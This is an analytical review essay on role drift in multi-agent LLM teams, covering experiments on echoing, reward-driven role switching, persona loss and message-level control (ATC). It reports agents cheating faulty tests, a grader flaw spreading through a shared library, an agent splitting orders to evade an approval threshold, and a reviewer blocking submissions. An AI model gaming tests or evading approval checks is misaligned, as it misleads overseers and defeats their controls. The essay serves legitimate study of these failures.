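Permissions work best when a role's limits concern which files and tools it can use. They can't stop a verifier from using a message to plan the next step, because writing messages is part of its job. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) proposes checking messages before other agents can read them. The method, Agent Trajectory Control, needs no access to the model's weights or activations, unlike the fine-tuning and steering that other researchers tried on ChatDev.

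Each role has a written contract. It lists what the agent must do, what it must not do, and which kinds of statement it may make, such as asserting, retrieving or delegating. Suppose an executor writes, "I will update the shared memory to mark this request as approved." An encoder first turns the message into a list of numbers, or vector. The program then calculates a role-drift score:

E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 D_ling + 0.75 D_logic

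D_out measures how much of the vector lies outside the directions typical of the agent's own role, and D_leak measures how much lies along the directions of other roles. D_ling adds up the kinds of statement the role may not make. D_logic counts breaches of the contract's rules, such as changing shared memory without permission.

The program next calculates a target vector that stays close to the original message but within the role, and a model rewrites the message to match that vector. In the example, the executor says it will answer only after the memory writer has updated the record and the verifier has confirmed the approval. The program then scores the new version and releases it.

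Maliha and colleagues tested ATC on teams of ten agents that all ran on the same model. The table compares ATC with role prompts alone and with a fixed workflow like MetaGPT's. EntCollabBench contains office tasks with separate permissions and approvals, and SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs. Role consistency is the percentage of turns that an automated judge found to be in role.

| Ten agents on one model | EntCollabBench: success | Role consistency | SWE-bench Verified: success | Role consistency |
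|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 61.3% | 72.6% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Fixed workflow | 68.1% | 82.6% | 36.9% | 78.6% |
| ATC | 74.6% | 91.8% | 42.3% | 88.7% |

With only role prompts, agents running on one model kept to their roles slightly better than a team with the same ten roles and five model families. The mixed team scored 69.7% for consistency on EntCollabBench. ATC's advantage was larger in mixed teams. With twelve agents, ATC succeeded on 76.4% of these tasks, compared with 66.8% for the fixed workflow.

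The written rules contributed less to the twelve-agent team's success than the measure of how far a message lay outside its role. The team's success rate fell from 76.4% to 71.6% without the rules and to 68.2% without the measure. The measure depends on examples of good behaviour for each role, so a company would have to collect examples as well as write rules.

The gains in task success are better evidence for ATC than the lower drift scores, because ATC rewrites messages to reduce drift. The reported call and token counts are hard to interpret. The full version of ATC rewrites every message, yet it used only 15.2 model calls per task, compared with 12.4 for role prompts alone. The role-prompt team reportedly generated 116,000 tokens in those 12.4 calls, although the settings limit each turn to 512. The token count may include text the models read, but it is still unclear how much computation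 the rewriting adds.

A contract could require a verifier to name the evidence for its verdict, which would catch a one-line approval. It would be less effective against a verifier that falsely claims to have checked every requirement, because a verifier is supposed to write that message. To catch the false claim, the harness would have to compare the message with the log of files the verifier opened, or run the tests itself.

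## Agents that drop a role because of a partner, a reward or a fact

An agent in ChatDev may leave its role because of a vague prompt, a job that overlaps with another agent's, its partner or the limits of its model, and the trace seldom shows which. Three experiments outside software companies are simpler because each has one main pressure working against the role: a partner with a different job, points for doing someone else's work, or evidence against the side the agent has to take.

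### A customer that talks like the hotel

Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce had pairs of agents negotiate a sale. In the hotel version, a customer agent has to book a room with Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night. Under its prompt, it earns a point for every dollar it saves and must keep its budget secret. The hotel agent earns points for profit. Each agent has its own tools, and the harness passes only messages between them. Other pairs traded cars or industrial supplies, and in a fourth setting a doctor agent advised a patient agent.

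GPT-4o, the judge model, checked every conversation that reached a deal for echoing in an agent's language, perspective or aims. It recorded which agent echoed and in which message the echoing started.

Some echoes are harmless. In one run, a hotel agent confirmed a room for "Mr. Smith" at $140, and the customer sent back almost the same confirmation, including the line "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" This did no harm because the deal was already done. In a supply negotiation, by contrast, an agent that was supposed to buy battery cells wrote a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each. An echo can also benefit the agent that makes it. A car dealer asked $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera, and the buyer replied, in a salesperson's voice, that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer agreed, which saved the buyer $1,000.

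The researchers paired 22 customer models and settings with three sellers, for 66 pairings and more than 2,500 conversations. Agents echoed in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of sales conversations and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 17% when buying supplies to 58% when buying a car. Most models echoed less in consultations with a doctor, but Llama-3.1-8B echoed in 30% of them, compared with 11.5% of sales conversations.

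Reasoning before each reply helped little. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for other models, and more reasoning effort made no difference. In their reasoning, the agents rarely checked which side they were on. One customer agent planned to give its requirements "back to the user", as if the hotel were its client. Telling customer agents that they were not responsible for the hotel's success did not solve the problem either.

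These rates depend on which model judges the conversations. In a sample of the same conversations, GPT-4o detected echoing in 28.0% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. People agreed with GPT-4o in 91.1% of 150 cases, so the large differences between models are probably real, but the exact rates are less certain.

The first echo came at turn 7.6 on average, which Shekkizhar and colleagues take as a sign that the role weakens as the conversation grows. But the conversations were short, averaging 9.6 turns with echoing and 8.7 without. Turn 7.6 is close to the end, when the seller is confirming the sale and the customer has little left to do but agree. Closing the deal may prompt the echo more than the length of the conversation does. Testing longer negotiations where no deal is close would distinguish the two explanations.

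The most effective remedy was a structured reply, in which the agent fills in a field with its role before writing its message. The harness passes on only the message. With this format, echoing fell to 9%. However, the researchers tested it only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models failed to combine the format with tools. The 9% therefore excludes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed most often, and can't be compared directly with the 70%.

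In another remedy, the harness added a reminder of the agent's role to the agent's own earlier messages. This backfired when one customer agent, which was already talking like hotel staff, copied the reminder and its heading into its next reply.

### Pairs of the same model and mixed pairs

The Salesforce results combine all three sellers, so they don't show whether two copies of one model echo more than two different models. Luo and Laban tested all nine pairings of three models as client and adviser. The table gives the share of conversations in which people found echoing, when the harness used an ordinary shared history.

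| Client's model | Adviser: GPT-4o-mini | Adviser: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Adviser: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | **82%** | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | **41%** | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | **19%** |

The same-model pairs, in bold, average 47% and the mixed pairs 33%. Both averages include each model equally often on each side, so the comparison is fair, although it covers only three models. The client's model makes a larger difference, with GPT-4o-mini averaging 67% as a client and Qwen-Plus 20%.

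All nine rates fell to zero when the harness relabelled the history for each agent, so sharing a model did no visible harm once the labels showed which messages were each copy's own. Mislabelling is a less likely cause at Salesforce, where each agent seems to have had a separate history with its own messages marked. *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026), which paired designers with programmers, also found that two copies of one model did not necessarily echo each other if they had different role prompts.

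In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) came closer than any of these experiments to removing the partner altogether. They gave ten copies of one model firm opinions for or against electric car subsidies and surveyed them over 20 rounds. Without discussion, every copy of all five models kept its side. With discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 copies ended on the side they had started on, while the GPT-4.1 copies kept theirs.

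The silent agents had no partners and also wrote no statements of their own, so the control doesn't isolate the partners' effect. Changing an opinion also differs from dropping a role. An agent that hears a good argument may have reason to change its mind, but an agent playing a customer has no reason to start acting as the hotel. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that copies of a current model can talk one another out of assigned positions.

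### The packer that went picking

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a warehouse with two agents. A picker brings items from the shelves to a transfer zone, and a packer ships them from there. The researchers say an agent earns 10 points for each operation it completes and loses 0.1 points for each idle second. The packer works faster than the picker, so it often has nothing to pack.

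The agents can't talk to each other. At each step they see the state of the transfer zone, the scores and each other's last action, and each has to maximize its own score. The packer can fetch items itself, and its prompt includes the name of its role but no instruction to keep to it.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer took over picking in nine of ten runs, four times from the start and five times at the second task. With GPT-4o-mini, the packer never took over and instead waited while its score fell, in one case to −18.8, which corresponds to more than three minutes of idling.

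One Gemini packer wrote that fetching the item "deviates from standard procedure" but was "an essential optimization" that would maximize its score. It could evidently still identify its own job. In echoing, by contrast, agents rarely seem to detect that their role has changed.

Huang and colleagues attribute the switch to the idle penalty and write that it might not occur without one. But they didn't run the warehouse without the penalty, or with a picker fast enough to keep the packer busy. A packer might also fetch items to get the order finished. Until someone runs those controls, the main evidence that the penalty causes the switch is the packers' own explanations.

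It is also unclear whether switching did harm. The researchers define role instability as a change that reduces the team's performance, but they counted every run in which an agent did the other's work, whatever the result. The team could well ship more orders when a fast packer helps a slow picker. In some runs, however, the packer hurried to take an item that the picker was already on its way to collect, wasting the picker's trip.

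#### Why the weaker model stayed

Huang and colleagues suggest that more capable models re-evaluate their goals and pursue the reward, while weaker ones stick rigidly to their roles. But they compared only one model of each kind, and the two came from different companies, so the models differ in many ways besides ability.

GPT-4o-mini kept its job to its own disadvantage, but it may not have done so out of loyalty. Its packer wrote that it had to be ready to act when the next item arrived, which suggests that it treated waiting as the best way to score, and it may never have considered picking.

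The only Gemini packer that stayed in its role had considered leaving, but concluded that only packing earned points and that fetching an item offered "no guaranteed reward". It stayed for its own benefit, and it understood the scoring differently from how the researchers describe it. If GPT-4o-mini read the rules the same way, it had less reason to leave its role than the setup implies.

Another experiment in the same paper supports the idea that GPT-4o-mini simply tends to carry on without questioning its instructions. The researchers gave models four unclear or mistaken requests, such as a trip to "Springfield" with no state. GPT-4o questioned all four when it worked alone, and GPT-4o-mini questioned one. A better test of loyalty would be to tell the packer plainly that picking earns 10 points and see whether it still waits.

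GPT-4o could also stick to a role too closely. When it worked as a chain of agents with fixed jobs, none of the agents questioned any of the four requests. One planner chose a Springfield for the user without asking, and another invented a visit to an ancient statue in Rhode Island. It would have been better to leave the role briefly and ask the user.

### Defending a statement against the evidence

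Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, tested agents that assess political statements, such as the claim that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without large job losses. A critical agent looks for weaknesses, a charitable agent looks for what is valid, and a balanced agent takes no side. Each receives a fact-check, writes an assessment and scores the statement's factual quality from −2 to 2. A judge model, Mistral Large, then classifies each assessment as critical, charitable or balanced.

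The main test used 30 English statements with five runs each. The prompt told the charitable agent to look for a valid core in each statement, even when the fact-check contradicted it. The table shows how often the agents kept their roles at each score.

| Agent's score for the statement | Charitable agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Critical agent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | No runs | 100% of 22 |
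| −1 | 0% of 75 | 78% of 72 |
| 0 | 51% of 35 | 0% of 2 |
| 1 | 100% of 40 | 0% of 32 |
| 2 | No runs | 0% of 22 |

The charitable agent fails to defend statements whose factual support falls below a certain level, which Dietrich calls the Epistemic Floor Effect. The critical agent's failure is Role-Prior Conflict, in which the model's knowledge from training overrides an instruction to attack a correct statement. For example, the critical agent sometimes endorsed the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants, which Dietrich says mainstream economics supports.

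The two names imply different sources: a fact-check in the prompt and knowledge in the weights. But the critical agent also received a fact-check, from the same model that played its role, so the experiment can't show whether the fact-check or the knowledge in the weights changed its answer. Running the critical agent without the fact-check would help separate the two.

Dietrich also argues that contrary evidence is harder on a defender than on an attacker, but the table shows no such asymmetry. Dietrich compares the two agents at a score of −1, where the charitable agent never kept its role and the critical agent usually did. The facts at that score support the critical agent. At a score of 1, where the facts are against it, the critical agent never kept its role either. The table therefore doesn't support Dietrich's comparison with the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory can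 be refuted but never proved.

A more serious problem is that each agent chose the score itself. An agent that finds a statement misleading will give it −1 and also write a critical assessment, so the scores and assessments in the table partly reflect the same judgment. A score from a separate model would make the pattern more convincing.

In another comparison, Dietrich varied the evidence separately. On German statements, replacing the fact-checker with one that found more contradictions (2.5 per statement instead of 1.3) reduced the charitable Claude agent's adherence from 48% to 33%, which fits the Epistemic Floor Effect. The same replacement did not significantly change adherence on English statements, or in either language when Mistral Large was the charitable agent.

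An agent's instructions can also lead it to drop its role. In the original system, the charitable agent kept its role in only 10% of runs. But its prompt included the rule that the fact-check "ALWAYS takes precedence", so the agent was following its prompt when it rejected a refuted claim.

#### Reversal and abandonment

An agent abandons its role when it stops arguing for its own side, and reverses it when it argues for the opposite side. If the charitable agent abandons its role, the statement loses its defender. If it reverses its role, the statement also gains a second critic, which looks like agreement between independent assessors when the assessments are combined.

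The figures show that Claude and Mistral differed in degree, although Dietrich describes Claude as reversing its role and Mistral as abandoning it. Claude failed to be charitable in 92 of 150 runs, and the reported averages imply that it turned critical in 57 of them and neutral in 35. Mistral failed in 48 of 144 runs and turned critical in 15. Mistral Large also judged its own assessments, which may have improved its results.

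An agent may be right to drop a role that conflicts with the evidence. A code reviewer told to find a fault in correct code does better to report that it found none. A system that depends on disagreement can ask for the strongest argument on each side and have another agent decide, so that no agent has to claim something it has evidence against.

### A simulation of long runs

These experiments are all short, but a software company might run its agents for months. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) covers that timescale by simulating 847 workflows of up to 1,847 interactions each. Rath gave the simulated agents characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, but did not observe real agents. In the simulation, drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems succeed at 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

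These numbers are projections from assumptions about how agents deteriorate, so they can't confirm that agents do deteriorate. The paper's significance tests compare simulated groups with each other. The wording sometimes obscures that the results are simulated, as when Rath refers to "our data" from financial services and to observation windows of 18 months.

The paper's lasting contribution may be its proposal for measuring drift, an index of twelve measures. One of them is role adherence, which Rath defines as the mutual information between agents and types of task, or how much the name of an agent reveals about the work it did:

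I(A; T) = Σ p(a, t) log₂ [p(a, t) / (p(a) p(t))]

Here p(a, t) is the share of all work in which agent a does task type t. Suppose a programmer and a reviewer each do half the work. If the programmer only writes code and the reviewer only reviews, the measure is 1 bit. If each does half the coding and half the reviewing, it is 0. But if they swap jobs completely, it is 1 bit again, so the measure can't detect a full role flip.

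Role adherence also makes up only a twelfth of the index. A team that lost all specialization but was otherwise perfectly stable would score about 0.92 out of 1, too high to trigger Rath's alarm, which goes off below 0.75.

Recorded sessions would be better evidence than a simulation. *ContextEcho* (2026) draws on 57 coding sessions of up to 9,643 steps to test whether 23 models keep the persona of a helpful programming assistant. However, that role is fairly easy for a chat model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models' activations stayed within the range of their default assistant persona in conversations about coding and moved furthest from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy. An agent playing a programmer may therefore keep its role longer than one playing a client or a chief executive.

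### Partners, habits and self-interest

An agent that echoes its partner could be copying that partner, or it could equally be falling back on habits from its training. A hotel agent serves customers, as a chat model does, so a customer agent would write much the same thing in either case. If copying were the whole explanation, sellers should echo customers about as often as customers echo sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that customers echoed more in all three kinds of sale, but they had chosen sellers partly because those models echoed little, which weakens the comparison. A better test would use two agents that both play private individuals, such as neighbours bargaining over a used sofa. Both neighbours would sound like shop assistants if habit were the cause, whereas copying would make one sound like the other.

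Agents can also become more alike without interacting. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave ten Claude Opus 5 agents a more varied set of opinions on the car subsidies, the spread of opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without discussion and to 0.16 with it, so discussion did not add to the convergence. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) gives a possible reason: without a human in the conversation, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. Copies of one model share that training, so they would settle into the same character. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, found that when no agent had a role, agents in groups built from one model behaved more alike than agents in mixed groups (similarity of 0.85 versus 0.56).

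Evidence probably has a similar effect. If a company gave the same fact-check to a defender and an attacker that run on one model, both might well reach the same verdict without exchanging messages. Dietrich's system normally uses a different model for each role, which should reduce this risk but did not prevent the failures in the table.

Self-interest, by contrast, needn't make copies of a model behave alike. The idle packer gains by picking, while the busy picker has no reason to pack, so two copies of one model would behave differently as long as their payoffs differed. Their self-interest also comes from the scoring rules in the prompt, not from any attachment to the job. Agents don't always act to gain points, either. The customer agents at Salesforce could gain points from a good deal, but many still began to speak for the seller.

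A model that keeps its role under one of these pressures may drop it under another. GPT-4o-mini kept its job in all ten warehouse runs, but as a client talking to another copy of itself, it echoed its partner in 82% of conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped its role under all three pressures. It had the highest echoing rates in the Salesforce tests, left the packing station in nine of ten runs, and, as a critic, defended the statement in all 54 runs where it had given a positive score.

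## Whether a role leaves lasting differences between copies

Partners, payoffs and evidence can make an agent depart from its role, but a role might also keep affecting an agent after the agent stops holding it. As long as the weights stay fixed, any lasting difference between copies must come from text that the harness saved. Experiments can measure how much that text affects an agent's behavior, and whether it preserves the whole job or only a few habits.

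### Four tests for a software company

ChatDev starts a new conversation in each phase, so its copies have little chance to carry the effects of a role from one phase to the next. For these tests, the harness would keep one long conversation per job, so a reviewer would write its tenth review in the same conversation as its first nine.

In a removal test, the harness deletes the reviewer's job description after ten reviews, then sends the reviewer a new file with a neutral request, such as "Help with this file." It does the same with a programmer after ten coding sessions. If the former reviewer lists defects and the former programmer rewrites the file, the difference between them has persisted without the job descriptions.

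In a swap test, two agents exchange job descriptions but keep their conversation histories. An agent resists its new role if it does the old work more often than an agent that starts the new job with no history. For example, the new programmer might keep sending comments instead of code.

A transfer test checks whether a former reviewer agent looks for faults more than a former programmer agent does when both are given work outside software, such as planning a conference. The people judging this don't know the agents' former jobs.

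The last test puts the role's interest in conflict with the project's. Suppose the past twenty reviews found no defects and each delayed a release by a day. The harness shows this record to the reviewer, the programmer and a copy without a role, and asks each whether the company should drop the review phase. If only the reviewer defends the phase, it may be protecting its job. The reviewer's prompt must not tell it to protect the phase, or the test would measure whether it follows instructions.

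Each test should run with the agent's own conversation, with an empty one, and with an equally long conversation from another job. Meaningless filler is a poor substitute for the conversation from another job. *ContextEcho* found that real coding sessions shifted many models away from their usual cautious tone, compared with filler of the same length, but that shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted them about as much. A former reviewer could therefore differ from a fresh copy simply because its input contains a long stretch of work. For the empty version, a test can borrow a useful method from *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which words its last question to make sense alone so that it can be asked unchanged in a five-turn conversation and in a fresh chat.

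The tests should also measure what agents do, because *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that persona prompts can change how models describe themselves without changing their behaviour to match. The choice of task matters too, since a programming puzzle with one right answer could hide a difference that an open-ended request would reveal. In *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025), the social backgrounds assigned to GPT-5 stopped making a difference on school mathematics but still affected its stated preferences.

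### When the role prompt disappears

The closest thing to a removal test happened by accident. Paul was a personal assistant agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Its software sent the persona prompt with the first message of a session but omitted it whenever the session resumed, though it kept the conversation history. In February 2026, after a series of automatic "heartbeat" checks, the agent replied to its user's greeting as if Paul were someone else.

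Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, reproduced the fault under controlled conditions. Each session had between one and 15 heartbeats, followed by a message from a person. None of 20 sessions failed when the harness sent the persona prompt on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it sent the prompt only once. In the failed sessions, the agent disowned the name Paul, didn't recognize the channel it was using, or replied with the standard acknowledgement for a heartbeat. Restoring the prompt made the agent resume the Paul persona in all ten sessions where this was tested.

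The conversation alone could sometimes sustain the persona. When a rich exchange between Paul and a person replaced the heartbeats, none of 20 agents rejected the name after the prompt was removed. This is a kind of persistence that depends entirely on the remaining context. It can also be hard to tell from an agent's ordinary replies whether the persona has persisted. In another version, where the user didn't address the agent as Paul, all ten agents without the prompt replied normally, but when asked directly who they were, all ten said they were Claude.

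The experiment is weaker as a test of roles. The missing text also contained instructions about heartbeats and information about the channel, so some failures may have come from missing facts (although restoring the persona without an explicit channel label worked just as well). The harness's own prompt, which identified the agent as Claude, also remained, so the agents had another identity to adopt. Finally, the main measure was the name an agent gave itself, and a reviewer that calls itself Claude may still list defects well.

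A job title may create little difference between copies in the first place. *The Assistant Axis* mapped 275 roles inside three open models and found reviewers, evaluators and engineers close to the default assistant, and ghosts and bards far from it. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B said it was Qwen. In conversations without a role prompt, a model's position relative to its default depended mainly on the latest user message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation. This suggests that a new request can quickly change that position, although each message also reflects the conversation before it.

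Playing a role for a long time can weaken it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The models drifted towards the way they behaved without a persona, even though the persona prompt stayed in place throughout. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the characters from the plain model. The characters faded faster when users brought tasks than when users interviewed them about themselves, and larger models drifted less. Software work consists mostly of tasks, so working as a reviewer for a long time might weaken that role too. The drift may be smaller than in the study, because a reviewer behaves more like the plain model than a character such as a vampire does.

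When a model has no conversation to draw on, its assigned persona disappears almost immediately once the description is removed from the prompt. In *As X, Do Y* (2026), 16 of 24 outputs contained some sign of the persona when its description was in the prompt, and one of 24 did when the description was absent.

### Trading prompts and memories

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the swap test. Fifty agents running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B shared a small social network and had no assigned task. Each had a fixed persona prompt and wrote its own memory. In one run, the researchers added an agent with an authoritarian persona. They then swapped personas or memories between saved copies of this agent and 20 ordinary agents, and tested the resulting agents on 40 tasks.

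The table gives each combination's average distance from the ordinary population, on a scale where 1 is the farthest point the authoritarian agent reached.

| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The memory changed an agent's behavior slightly more than the persona did, and the stored text had an even stronger effect in the running network. An ordinary agent that kept its persona but received the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation did nothing on the network for 24 hours, like the authoritarian agent, which was inactive by then. The ordinary agent took 49 actions when left unchanged. When two active agents exchanged only their personas, their activity levels changed, but they largely kept their preferences for public posts or private messages.

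An agent in ChatDev with a new job description and an old conversation might resist its new role in the same way. But the resistance would come from the conversation, so a new agent given the same history would resist just as much. Alisch and colleagues also used only one authoritarian donor, which was easy to imitate because it was silent. Their personas were biographies, and an order to write code would probably have more effect than a description of somebody's character.

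Roles with explicit instructions seem to transfer easily between agents. In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) derived roles from earlier conversations between question-answering agents and trained a model to use them. When they moved a role to another agent or another turn, the characteristic behaviour moved with it. However, these agents worked from a shared history, so they had little private text that could have kept them in an old role.

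Stored text can even carry behaviour to a different model. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) replaced the model behind an agent between sessions and kept the text of the earlier sessions. The new model's performance shifted towards the old model's, with a correlation of 0.93 between the size of the shift and the original gap between the models. Some of that correlation is built in, because both quantities subtract the new model's own score. But each swap replaced all the weights, so any influence the old model had on the new one came through the text.

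### A habit on a new problem

The clearest evidence on transfer concerns cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. GPT-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

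Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty team record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. In another experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 168 agents in each group. The habit therefore carried over mainly when the agent still had the earlier conversation. The notes may have left out the cheat, so more of the habit might have carried over with fuller notes.

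In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The system never labelled a submission accepted in those networks, so the agents may have learned less from cheating. Whether cheating carries over to a later problem could also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

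Vaid's agents all had the same job, and cheating isn't a role. Testing whether a role leaves lasting differences in a company would require a version of the study in which only the reviewers learn a habit, such as approving code after reading only its tests. If they kept that habit when they moved to programming, they would differ from the other programmers, at least until the harness cleared their conversations.

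Shared text can instead make agents more alike. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the trick spread through a shared library. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the last 34 problems. A library that every role can read won't keep the roles different, but separate notes for each role could.

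### The role against the project

In most experiments on divided loyalty, researchers write the conflict into the prompt. *Even More Deception* (2026) gave players of Werewolf, a game of hidden teams, the aim of helping their team, surviving as individuals or sabotaging the team. The players' reasoning fell into distinct groups according to their aim. The idle packer that went picking also followed an interest supplied by its scoring rules. Because these agents were assigned their interests, the results don't show whether an agent would develop one from its job.

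*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams with single agents on the same model. Over 12 tasks, two of them in software, the teams did better on business goals but followed ethical guidelines less closely. Working as an organization evidently changed which goals the model served, without changing its weights. But the conflict was between the whole organization's goal and an outside rule, so the result doesn't show whether a reviewer would put reviewing ahead of the product. The result can also be explained without any lasting effect, because the team's instructions and messages were present while it worked.

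The test with the unnecessary review phase would separate these possibilities better. If the reviewer defended the phase while its role prompt was present but recommended dropping it once the prompt was removed, its loyalty would be part of the current role. If it kept defending the phase after that and stopped only when the harness deleted its conversation, its loyalty would have outlasted the prompt but would still depend on the conversation's text.

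### Do role violations reveal one shared set of goals?

Copies of one model often leave their roles, but this doesn't show that they share the same underlying goals. An agent may leave its role because it is bad at following instructions, whatever its goals are. In ChatDev, agents running CodeLlama disobeyed their roles far more often than agents running Qwen, although the copies in each company shared their weights.

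The direction of the violations provides a better argument. ChatDev's executive, product officer and reviewer all tend to do the programmer's work. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw very different characters drift towards the model's default behaviour. Copies can also make matching choices without talking. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to settle who would take which goal when they conflicted, and with several models they agreed more than 90% of the time. If copies return to one character whenever their roles weaken, they may well share that character's goals too.

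I think the best reply is that a shared habit is enough to explain the same pattern.

An agent pursuing a goal should change its method when that method stops working, while a habit may continue regardless. ChatDev's reviewer rewrites code in a reply that the harness saves only as a comment, which does little to serve a shared goal of finishing the program. Shared goals should also cause more violations in teams built from one model than in mixed teams, but in the tests of Agent Trajectory Control, the single-model team kept to its roles slightly better. When Anthropic gave three copies conflicting targets on one server, they attacked one another despite having the same weights.

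A company could test the stronger argument by making overstepping harmful. For example, the release system could reject any program containing code the reviewer wrote, and the agents could learn this from its log. Copies that cared about the finished program should stop overstepping once they had seen a few rejections. If they kept overstepping, habit would be the better explanation.

### Is ignored input the beginning of rivalry?

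Rival departments in human organizations hold back information and discount outside advice, usually without acknowledging the rivalry, and each may sincerely believe it is doing its job. Agents that ignore input or withhold information could be behaving similarly. *Towards a Responsible LLM-empowered Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) traces conflict between agents to mismatched objectives and unequal knowledge, and a company with separate roles can easily have both.

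*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical conflict between two agents with different roles. An inventory agent is meant to keep shelves full, and a cash-flow agent is meant to reduce the money tied up in stock. When the cash-flow agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses money.

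The nearest real case is the reviewer in *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which worked with a planner and an executor on mathematics and science problems. The team could submit an answer only when the reviewer approved it, and received a hint after a failed submission. The reviewer often refused, even before the team had received any feedback. Teams without roles submitted more often and recovered from a wrong first answer more often in all five combinations of model and benchmark. When the harness forced gemma-4's team to submit in every cycle, its recovery rate rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. From the results alone, the reviewer looks like a department that protects its veto even when doing so harms the project.

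The reviewer's instructions explain its behaviour more simply than the idea that it valued its veto, and there was no sign in the experiment that it did. The instructions allowed it to approve only a complete answer in the right form and required it to send the work back after a failure. When submission was forced, the team kept its role prompts and did about as well as the team without roles, so the harm came from the rule about who could submit.

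Lost context and missing instructions can explain many of the other cases. A programmer can't answer a bug report that the harness has cut from its history, and HyperAgent's Navigator may not have shared its repair because its job was only to find code. Yang, Thakur and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a solver made more use of criticism when the harness placed that criticism in the solver's own working context. If the solver had been ignoring criticism out of rivalry, moving it shouldn't have helped. Some agents do ignore input they have plainly received. In MAST's painting problem, one agent approved a correct answer but kept its own wrong one. That agent gained nothing by being wrong, and a reasoning error explains its behavior well enough.

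Vaid's agents also were not generally dismissive of other agents' work. All 84 copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, while 72 of 84 did so when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. These teammates had the same job, however, so the comparison did not test how agents treat work from another department.

A harness could test for rivalry directly by sending a programmer the same bug report in the same place, signed by a reviewer, by another programmer or by nobody. If the programmer ignored the reviewer's version more often, especially when admitting the bug would lower its own score, rivalry would become a serious explanation. If the signature made no difference but repeating the report helped, the programmer had probably lost track of the report. If the problem went away after adding a line that told the programmer to answer every report, the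 original prompt had been missing that instruction.
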